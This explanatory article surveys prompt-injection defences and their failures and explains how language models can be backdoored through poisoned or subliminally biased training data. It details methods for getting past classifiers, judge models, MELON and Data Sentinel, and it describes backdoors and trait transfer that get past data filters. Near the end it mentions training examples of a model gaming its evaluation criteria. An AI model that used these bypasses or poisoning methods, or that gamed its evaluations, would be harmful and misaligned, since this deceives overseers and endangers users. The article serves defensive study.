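Classifiers can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because hostile documents are usually rare. Suppose a company processes 100,000 documents, of which 10 are hostile. A classifier that detects 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 10 hostile documents and 1,000 harmless ones.

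- Real alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 = 999.9
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%

To make half the alarms real, the company would need to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,000. The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common attacks are. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs that found hidden instructions in around 1% of them. If attacks were that common, the classifier would raise 990 real alarms and 990 false ones per 100,000 CVs without any change to its false-alarm rate.

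Small tests can't establish false-alarm rates this low. ResumeShield raised no false alarms on 32 clean CVs, but a true rate of 9% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged documents. If people review them, they read about 1,010 documents instead of 100,000 and still find nearly all the hostile ones. A system that blocks them automatically loses about 1,000 legitimate documents. Blocking can also remove useful information when the alarm is correct, since a hostile email may contain something the user needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a test in which an agent protected by the classifier PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack, because the classifier discarded each flagged document whole.

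### A second model as judge

A system can also use a second language model to check whether a text contains an attack. This model can take in more context than a small classifier can, including the user's request and the agent's next action. But it also has to process the attacker's text, and no enforced boundary separates that text from its instructions. An attacker can therefore write text that manipulates both models.

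Some defences observe what the text does to a model instead of asking for an opinion on it. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key, followed by the incoming text, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed instructions in the text. Nasr and colleagues got around this with text that redefined the task rather than openly replacing it. For example, they turned a request to classify a message as positive or negative into a request to judge whether it was spam, with sentiment as one of the clues.

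Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with one to summarise the documents and other tool results from the first run. If the agent calls the same tool in both runs, the call can't have come from the user's request, so MELON treats it as planted. An attacker who knows the design can tell the model to ignore the planted instruction whenever the task is a summary. The call then appears only in the first run, and MELON lets it through.

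### The limits of filtering by meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that these failures reflect a general limit on filters that judge meaning. The paper considers a company that screens a model's inputs and outputs to keep users from obtaining harmful content, so the attacker is the user. In the paper's terms, a syntactic rule might forbid any word from a list of slurs, while a semantic rule might forbid instructions for committing a crime.

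Their first argument concerns programs, which models can both read and write. Rice's theorem shows that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For any program A, one can write a new program that runs A in isolation and then, if A finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when A finishes. A perfect filter for harmful programs could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

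Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have finite memory and limits on the length of inputs and outputs. The theorem also allows for a filter that rejects every program it cannot verify. Such a filter would let nothing harmful through, but it would also reject some harmless programs, because the theorem rules out a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction.

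The second argument does cover inputs and outputs of limited length. If a text is harmful, an encrypted copy is equally harmful to a reader who has the key. If a company permits some texts and forbids others, every permitted text stands for a forbidden one in some code, and the company doesn't know which codes the user has. By this reasoning, the company has to forbid the permitted texts too, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or nothing.

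The proof is weaker in practice because it allows codes made for a single message. If a user's private codebook lists "good morning" as the code for a complete piece of malware, the user already has the malware and learns nothing from the model. A general cipher is a more realistic threat, because the user can choose it before knowing the answer. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with a request to a model that can run code, in which both the input and the output have their letters shifted along the alphabet. A company could refuse to output text that looks encrypted, but this would inconvenience some legitimate users and would not catch a message disguised as normal prose.

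Their third argument concerns what they call mosaic prompts, which need no code. A user who wants ransomware (a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key) can request its components in separate conversations. Each component may be harmless on its own, since backup software also has to find and encrypt files. A filter that examines one exchange at a time has no grounds to reject any of these requests. The user has to know how to combine the components, though the model might help with that too.

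Like the inseparability theorem, these arguments don't show how often attacks succeed. They also apply only partly to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker can't hold a series of conversations with the victim's assistant and needs it to decode and follow the planted text. The mosaic problem does apply to an agent's actions. Opening a confidential file and sending an email may each be permitted, but doing one after the other can leak the file. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a security problem, using access controls and user monitoring. Limiting an agent's actions follows the same approach.

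### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting marks untrusted text to help the main model judge which instructions to ignore. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, each combined with a system prompt that explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character, so the marking runs all the way through it. Encoding converts the text to base64 or a similar encoding, which the model has to decode.

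The researchers, all at Microsoft, tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations of one simple attack, which told the model to reply only with a particular keyword. The attack success rate was the share of documents that produced the keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised documents, delimiting roughly halved the rate from about 60%. In a separate comparison, datamarking lowered it from about 50% to 3.1%. Encoding lowered it to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for answering questions, but badly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. GPT-4 handled encoded text without a comparable loss.

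An attacker who learns the delimiter can forge it, much as attackers forge role markers. Hines and colleagues suggest choosing the marking character from a range that Unicode reserves for private use. Software can then delete any characters in that range from incoming text before adding its own.

There is some doubt about why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues attribute its effect to a continuous signal of the text's provenance. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of a variant that inserts a control token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The tests indicated that the variant worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. The researchers expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some other languages. If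 their explanation is right, part of the benefit comes from damaging the attacker's text, and an attacker can look for wording that survives the damage. The explanation may not apply equally to datamarking, which mostly leaves words whole instead of splitting them.

### Training on instruction priority

Developers can also train a model to prioritize instructions by source. The developer's system prompt ranks above the user's message, and text from documents and tools has no authority to redirect the agent. OpenAI and others call this ranking an instruction hierarchy.

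One training method uses imitation. The developer records the agent's actions on a task with clean documents, then plants an instruction in one of the documents and adjusts the weights to make the original actions more probable. Another method, reinforcement learning, lets the agent act on the contaminated task and scores the outcome:

reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The reward is 1 only if the agent does its job and ignores the attack. Refusing does not earn the reward, because the user still needs the rest of the document.

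*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score gives 0 to an agent that ignores the attack but stops too early, the same as to one that obeys the attacker, and does not show which step went wrong. In the paper's tests, imitation training cut the share of clean tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40.21% to about 16%, and reinforcement learning cut it to between 26% and 30%. This is likely because the agent learned to give up whenever a document contained anything resembling a command, although the researchers did not confirm this.

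The other weakness is the choice of training attacks, because a model trained to resist a fixed set may learn that set's particular phrases and tricks. Nasr and colleagues report that most successful attacks on models trained this way imitated system-level instructions. They compare these models with image classifiers, which gained little protection from training on attacks prepared in advance. Generating new attacks throughout training made the classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only to the kinds of attack covered in training.

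### Attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 published defences, including most of these. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but those evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or general search programs not adapted to the defence.

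The new attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the scores to propose better ones. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the weights of the model that wrote the texts were also updated after each round. A third attack used gradients. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Some defences target jailbreaks and others target prompt injection, so the researchers kept each defence's original type of test where they could.

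| Defence | How it works | Strongest automated result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks text by source | over 95%, search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the document | over 95%, search |
| RPO | adds an optimised safety prompt | 98%, reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | trains against jailbreaks | 100%, reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | trains on marked instructions and data | every case tested, reinforcement learning |
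| MetaSecAlign | trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96%, search |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detect attacks with a classifier | over 90% for each, search |
| PIGuard | detects attacks with a classifier | 71%, search |
| Data Sentinel | checks for a secret key | bypassed in every case, reinforcement learning |
| MELON | compares two runs of the agent | 95%, search with knowledge of the design |

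These defences had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate. Knowing the defence helped the attacker but was not always necessary. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the second run. Combining detectors did not solve the problem either, because the attacks still got past the model and every detector tested.

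People did at least as well as the programs. Competitors produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. This compares one program with the best result from hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would outperform the search.

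The percentages in the table apply to attackers who can revise their text using feedback, so they do not give the chance that a single email will work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, and the search against the classifiers received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider would often lack. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a defence can be broken, but the results are little help in estimating how much effort a real attack would take.

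The result for Spotlighting may also depend on the version. Nasr and colleagues describe the defence as using delimiter tokens, a version that Hines and colleagues had already advised against because better ones existed. The Nasr study therefore gives less direct evidence about the datamarking and encoding versions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting together with hardened system prompts and a detection product called Prompt Shields. Such combinations have practical value because even a detector that a determined attacker can defeat will stop some careless attacks.

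### Do more attack examples make training better?

If fixed collections of attacks are too narrow, a program can generate many more for training. He et al. tested whether the program that finds the most attacks also provides the best training. They ran two attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%.

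The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each collection, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, which gave four comparisons. They tested the agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks not used in training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training | Attacks collected, RL-Hammer / PISmith | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith |
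|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 / 7,132 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 / 7,132 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 / 1,783 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 1,671 / 1,783 | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but the evidence is less strong than that count suggests. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size and the results differed by only one or two tasks. Only the Qwen comparisons involved a much larger collection, which gave a weaker defence in one and a stronger defence in the other. The only large difference, 11 tasks against 19 out of 40, is borderline by the usual statistical tests. The study shows that a larger collection does not guarantee a stronger defence, but not that more examples generally do harm.

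He and colleagues suspect that the generators find a few tricks and repeat them in new words. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then used a statistical method to reduce the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. They scored how well each set accounted for a separate group of attacks, from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, while PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after early training. Both generators kept finding successful attacks, but these added little to the range of strategies.

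Their own generator, PIPETTE, earns an additional reward for variety:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds, and E measures how completely the known strategies explain it, so a reworded version of a known attack earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE's scores on the same scale reached about 0.60 and 0.77. An attacker that revised its text over roughly 250 attempts succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 tasks against agents trained with the full method, which also changes how the defender learns. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks after training, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before.

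These results are promising, but the test was limited. Help Net Security notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, that the adaptive attackers used a model with only 4 billion weights, and that nobody has compared the variety scores with human judgements. A stronger attacker might find more weaknesses.

### Injection rates in recent models

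Even a very low success rate can matter to an attacker who can try many times. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Results for Anthropic's Claude models can be used to check whether attempts are independent. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injections and estimates how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the benchmark results for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reports a different test for Opus 4.6, in which the model operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers the later models, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s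 Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures. The last column below shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, reported | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
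| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The reported figures are always lower than independence would predict, most clearly after many attempts. We would expect this if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%. If every attempt independently had that chance, at least one would succeed in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The actual figure would be about 10%, because repeated attempts don't help in the scenarios where attacks never succeed.

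The 63% in the first calculation therefore fits an attacker who spreads different attempts over many unrelated systems better than one who keeps attacking a single system. An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than a fixed rate implies, which would raise the estimate.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, even with safeguards, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models resisted direct attacks in chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

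OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement on both kinds. In the company's own tests, the share of queries on which the model resisted indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. For direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions, the share was 99.99%. Another test placed improper instructions from other agents on a simulated message board. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

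OpenAI's internal injection tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses to train its models, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular. On Gray Swan's external benchmark, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not a sound basis for ranking the two models. The figures quoted by Schneier on Security put GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0% for the same model, so the two companies evidently used different attacks or settings. Each company's card can be used to compare its own successive models, and both show clear progress.

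The Gray Swan results for Astra are also weak evidence of how it would handle adaptive attackers. The 1,810 attacks came from contests held no later than April 2026, months before Astra's release, so they were probably not tuned against it. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had done well against fixed attacks of this kind.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attacks will not be a random sample, because attackers will concentrate on whatever scenarios turn out to be weak.

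## Can poisoned training data be found by inspecting it?

A planted instruction has to be in the context window when the model responds. Poisoned training data takes effect earlier, by changing the model's weights, and the text may no longer be available when someone uses the model. Inspecting the data before training can reveal nonsense, openly malicious text and files that have changed since they were collected. Inspection is less reliable when every example is true and harmless, and it has mostly failed in tests where a model wrote innocuous examples under a hidden instruction to favour something.

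### From document to behaviour

Developers collect pretraining text by crawling websites and downloading published datasets. For fine-tuning, they write examples, buy them from contractors or generate them with another model. Software then shuffles the text and feeds it to the model in batches.

At each position in a document, training compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows:

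loss = −log p(actual next token)

The loss is large if the model considered the actual token unlikely. The gradient shows how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, and training moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Training on one document changes the model very little. But if a rare phrase comes before nonsense in hundreds of documents, the small changes add up, and the model learns to produce nonsense after that phrase. These changes don't depend on who wrote the documents or why.

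The usual checks on a dataset each cover only part of this problem. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, shows whether a file matches an earlier copy but not whether that copy was safe. Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it stops an attacker who posts one page thousands of times but not one who writes 250 different pages. Malware scanners search for dangerous code, so they miss poisoned data that consists of false statements or lists of numbers. Outlier and quality filters score documents on statistics such as perplexity, or on their resemblance to text the developer considers good. They can catch gibberish and spam, but poisoned documents written fluently on ordinary subjects get normal scores and pass through.

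### An attack that a hash stops

Some large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content.

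"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" calculates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Earlier poisoning attacks on this kind of data had often needed to control only 0.01% of it.

Dataset maintainers can prevent the substitution by publishing a hash, or fingerprint, of each original image, so that the user's software can discard any download that does not match. Nobody has to look at the picture, so this attack is syntactic by the definitions used here. Six of the ten datasets adopted the check after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem. Resizing or re-encoding an image also changes its hash, so users lose some legitimate pictures.

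Hashes do not stop frontrunning, a second attack from the same study. Wikipedia periodically publishes a snapshot of its articles, and its software copies them in a predictable order. An attacker can work out to the minute when the software will copy a given article and vandalise the page just beforehand. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the bad version. The snapshot's hash will be correct because the snapshot really does contain the vandalised text. Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or delaying the snapshot and applying moderators' corrections first. The second remedy works only if a moderator recognises the edit as bad.

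### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each.

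Researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The models continued 300 passages with and without the trigger. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

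The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the standard training runs used about 20 tokens per weight. The poisoned share of the data was therefore tiny:

```
Poisoned tokens:       250 × 1,680 = 420,000
600-million model:     420,000 ÷ 12 billion  ≈ 0.0035%
13-billion model:      420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%
```

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. An earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Poisoning the same share of the largest model's data would take about 155,000 documents of this length.

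One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the association. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about harmful behaviour in deployed models. Gibberish output is a nuisance rather than a subtle manipulation, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They also put the documents directly into the training data, although a perplexity filter would probably have caught many of them because each contained a long run of random tokens. The largest model was small by current standards, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough for a leading model is an extrapolation.

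Developers also train models further after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that. In a separate experiment, they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German.

Their fine-tuning experiment comes closer to a harmful attack. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This attack would require access to the fine-tuning data and not just the ability to publish a web page. An attacker could get that access by, for example, working for a contractor that supplies the data.

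### Openly malicious examples

Poison that contains strange words or harmful answers is fairly easy to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a published backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples all contain an odd invented word. One filter flagged words that occur unusually often. The other used a language model to look for suspicious themes in a sample of the data, then remove the examples that matched them. Both caught every poisoned example. The word filter raised no false alarms, and the language model wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples.

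An attacker can choose a less conspicuous trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concrete triggers, such as an inserted word, from meta-triggers, such as a topic or a type of sentence structure. Counting unusual words will not reveal a trigger made of common words in a common grammatical pattern. The answers in the poisoned examples may still look wrong, unless the attack is what Fendley and colleagues call clean-label, meaning that a person checking each example would consider its label correct.

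### Harmless facts that generalise badly

Jan Betley and colleagues described a clean-label problem of this kind in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) when asked for a bird species. All 208 names were real, but people no longer use them. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the model took on a 19th-century persona that extended beyond birds. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

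The researchers made the discovery by accident. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had initially overlooked that the names were archaic, so even people who knew the dataset well had missed the property that mattered. A plausible explanation is that the model had mostly seen these names in old books, so writing like an old book made the answers more probable.

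Another of Betley's datasets contained 90 biographical details that all fit Adolf Hitler, but each was harmless and didn't identify him on its own. A model fine-tuned on them adopted a Hitler persona. When the researchers added a trigger to these examples and mixed them with 3,000 other harmless ones, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

Betley and colleagues describe an inductive backdoor, in which the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. Neither has to appear in the training data, so an inspector could search it for the trigger and find nothing. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film in the series. When they told it that the year was 1984, the first film's release year, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator.

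This kind of poison is semantic because it works through what the examples mean together. As with mosaic prompts, judging each piece separately misses the harm, but a reader who knows what to look for can still find it. Draganov and colleagues gave a language-model judge a full description of the attack, and it caught all the Hitler examples and all the examples in another Betley dataset, about Israeli dishes. A word-frequency filter with similar advantages caught all the Hitler examples but none of the ones about dishes. A developer who doesn't expect a particular attack can't give the judge such a description.

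### Traits carried by unrelated data

Some training data can pass on a trait that no reader could identify from the data's meaning. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After removing anything that referred to owls, they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

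The transfer usually works only if the teacher and student start from the same base model weights. When Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect nearly vanished. Later researchers traced much of the signal to a few divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different digits. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), hiding those positions from the student during training mostly stops the transfer.

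Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how the numbers carry the preference. They compared a model's internal vectors, known as activations, in two ways:

```
teacher vector = average(activations with the owl instruction
                         − activations with a neutral instruction)

student vector = average(activations after fine-tuning
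                         − activations before fine-tuning)
```

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the teacher vector to an untrained model's activations, a technique called steering, made the model generate numbers that passed on the trait. Removing the vector from a teacher that still had the instruction eliminated nearly all of the effect. Cancelling the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of its learned preference.

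On this account, the teacher vector makes the model talk about owls and also slightly changes which digits it produces. Filtering removes the talk about owls but leaves the change in digits. A student with the same weights can match those digits by learning a similar vector, which also gives it a preference for owls. In a different model, the direction that represents owls affects digits differently, so matching the teacher's digits does not lead the student to learn it. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Steering could not induce a preference for four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen, and students did not pick up a preference for any of those four.

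There is some dispute about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments use LoRA, a common and cheap way to fine-tune a model. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

A and B are thin matrices, α controls the size of the correction, and r is its rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. With so few numbers to adjust, the model may learn a change that matches the teacher's digits but also affects its own preferences.

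Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depends strongly on the LoRA rank. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50.4% to 19.9% when the test used a different system prompt from the one in training.

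The effect does seem "fragile", but calling it an "artifact" of LoRA may go too far. Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models, using a fine-tuning service whose method is not public. Clarke and colleagues later saw a trait pass to a small Gemma model under full fine-tuning, although it usually faded as training continued. Even if the effect is a side effect of LoRA, it still matters to the many people who use LoRA.

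Besides preferences, researchers have transferred backdoors and a new skill, which was predicting the outputs of a small random neural network (*Beyond Owls*, 2026). But demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples (*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, 2026). An attacker would have trouble scattering that many across the web, so a company that supplies entire fine-tuning datasets is a more realistic source.

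### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to work between unrelated models. They told a teacher model to answer the 52,000 ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset concisely while feeling positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any with a trace of visible sentiment.

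The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. One example converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Yet models trained on the data began naming the target as their favourite, which models trained on clean data almost never did. This happened even when the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 and the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The researchers report that the attack survived 11 defences. The table shows the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 mini, measured as the share of about 50 "name your favourite" questions that it answered with the target.

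| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of examples at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter tuned to the attack | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
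| Four outlier-detection methods, lowest to highest result | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on real poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The first row is a control, which leaves ten serious defences. Each result is based on about 50 questions, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance.

The word filters and judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, roughly the rate at which they flagged clean ones. Lack of ability doesn't fully explain the judge's failure, because a similar judge found all 1,035 examples that hid coded messages in a different dataset when it was given a description of the attack and its codebook. The classifier correctly identified an example's target, or that it had none, about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options.

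The four outlier-detection methods (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest) convert each example into a vector and look for examples that differ from the rest. They were unlikely to work here because the biased teacher had written every example, leaving no clean majority for comparison. The test therefore provides little evidence of how they would perform on a partly poisoned dataset.

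Paraphrasing weakened the attack more than the researchers' description of "marginal reductions" suggests, but did not reliably remove it. It cut the attack's success rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% and more than halved two other rates, but did not help with the UK. On the larger GPT-4.1, the rate for Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%.

The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Open-ended requests, such as one for a story, transmitted the trait much better than requests with few reasonable answers. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

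Draganov and colleagues suspect that models from different companies learn similar associations from similar pretraining text. A model that favours Britain may use slightly different words, and another model may associate those words with Britain. The informed judge removed one answer from the UK dataset that listed "bin liners" for a party, and the paraphrasing model changed that phrase to "trash bags". Steering vectors did not reproduce the attack well, so the explanation for number sequences may not apply here.

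### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to a poisoned dataset can make the poison more effective if it has a trigger. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had generated for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

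They explain that the student can associate German with either Michael's name or the number task, because the two always occur together in the poisoned data. Associating it with the task takes a smaller change to the model, but that association has no effect in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task alone does not go with German, so the student associates German with the name instead.

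Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the trait that appears in conversations containing the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to associating the trait with the task and with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples:

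- No clean examples: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%
- 100,000 clean examples of the same task: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%
- 100,000 unrelated examples: about 3%

The constants were not measured, so the closeness to 72% is not evidence for the formula. The formula does capture the general pattern, including the finding that unrelated instructions did not activate the German backdoor, but it does not explain why a very large amount of poisoned data can sometimes work without clean data.

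Adding clean examples also strengthened the effect of poisoned ones in tests outside subliminal learning. In one test, the poisoned data consisted of 600 archaic bird names addressed to a user named Michael. Adding 20,000 modern bird names addressed to other users raised the rate of 19th-century answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its evaluation criteria under a system prompt that asked for this. Adding clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

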